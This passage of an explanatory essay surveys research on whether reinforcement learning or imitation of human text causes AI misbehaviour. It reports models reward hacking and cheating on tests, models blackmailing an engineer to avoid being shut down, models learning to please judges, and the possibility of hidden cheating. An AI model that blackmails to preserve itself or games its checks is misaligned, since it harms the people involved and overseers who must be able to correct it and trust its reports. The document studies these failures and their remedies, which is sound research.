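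A model can acquire the fault through reinforcement learning or through imitation. In imitation learning, somebody has to put the bad examples in the data, but in reinforcement learning the model can find a cheat that nobody knew about and then train on its own success. This makes faults harder to keep out of reinforcement learning, even when the damage they do afterwards is similar.

Documents that only describe cheating can also affect a model's behavior. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on text that discussed Claude's tendency to cheat but contained no examples of it. The models then cheated more or less often, depending on the documents. In the replication at the UK AI Security Institute, the invented documents made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B misbehave more even before reinforcement learning began, which MacDiarmid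 and colleagues had not seen in their own model.

Human text has flaws too, including popular misconceptions, which language models repeated long before developers used reinforcement learning to train them to reason. Telling people what they already believe is normal human behaviour, but it is still a failure in a system that people rely on for facts.

A more alarming example comes from tests in which a model reads a company's emails and learns that it is about to be shut down and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes blackmailed the engineer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the main cause in Claude 4 was neither the training meant to make it behave well nor the training meant to make it more capable. Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, so it hadn't covered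 an AI that acts by itself with email and other tools. In that unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on what human text had taught it to expect of an AI character, probably in large part through science fiction.

Several experiments support this explanation. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a different name, as if the trained character no longer applied. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

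Training on examples of good behaviour helped less than training on examples that also gave good reasons for it. Training a model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted similar temptations reduced its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised a person facing an ethical dilemma, reduced the rate just as much.

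Kutasov and colleagues found that their models kept improving as reinforcement learning continued. If reinforcement learning had caused the blackmail, more of it should have made the models worse. But the researchers used only environments that teach models to avoid harm, so the result is little evidence about training for mathematics or code. They also don't claim that their remedies would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

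### Rewarding good conduct

OpenAI has tried using reinforcement learning to improve a model's general character. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) describes a study in which the company rewarded a model for truthfulness, acceptance of correction and openness about its own thinking in realistic situations. The model improved on several broader tests of its conduct. Samyani and Jozdien repeated the work with the open model GPT-OSS-20B, using about 51,000 practice answers. Their trained model behaved better in subjects it hadn't trained on and was harder to push into playing a bad character.

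The same training had much weaker effects on two other open models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their artificial training data wasn't good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve. Rewarding good conduct also requires a person or another model to judge it, so the model being trained could learn to please the judge, much as Mythos Preview learned to add disclaimers.

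However, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports a finding that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Both companies still rely heavily on reinforcement learning. If the finding holds up, cheating doesn't have to increase with more reinforcement learning, though a model that has learned to hide its cheating would also appear to cheat less.

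### Comparing models with and without reinforcement learning

The most informative experiment would start with two copies of one base model and train them to the same level of ability, one with reinforcement learning and one without. Any difference in behavior would then be due to the training method. The copies must be equally able because a weaker model might cheat less only because it can't find ways to cheat, or cheat more because it can't solve the tasks honestly.

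Google DeepMind has come closest to answering this question. Its interpretability team gave the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning, on Google's usual mixture of examples, and compared them with the finished models, which had also been through reinforcement learning.

The tests covered ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, and harmless requests that sound harmful. In another test, the models had to speed up a program. A script they couldn't edit timed the result, and a separate model judged whether they had cheated. The researchers also compared how the models responded to 50,000 anonymised messages from real users. The supervised versions and the finished products behaved very similarly across the tests, which surprised the researchers. They concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together account for most of Gemini's safety-related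 behaviour.

This result is a serious problem for the view that reinforcement learning causes most failures, but the experiment compared stages of training, not models of equal ability. The supervised examples may also include answers from earlier models, which could have passed on some effects of reinforcement learning. The team warns that the result may not apply to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini.

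The Gemini result is compatible with Anthropic's experiment on 80 faulty environments. Reinforcement learning changed Gemini's conduct very little under Google's normal rewards, but it changed Claude's a great deal when the rewards favoured cheating. Measuring only how much reinforcement learning a model has had would miss this difference. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers could trace a fault to specific rewards.

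Matching the two copies for ability will be difficult. The easiest way to make a model reason well without reinforcement learning is to have it imitate a model trained with reinforcement learning, but it may then copy that model's faults as well as its skill. Researchers could instead train it only on solutions written by people, but there may be too few of these for the hardest tasks that AI systems now complete.
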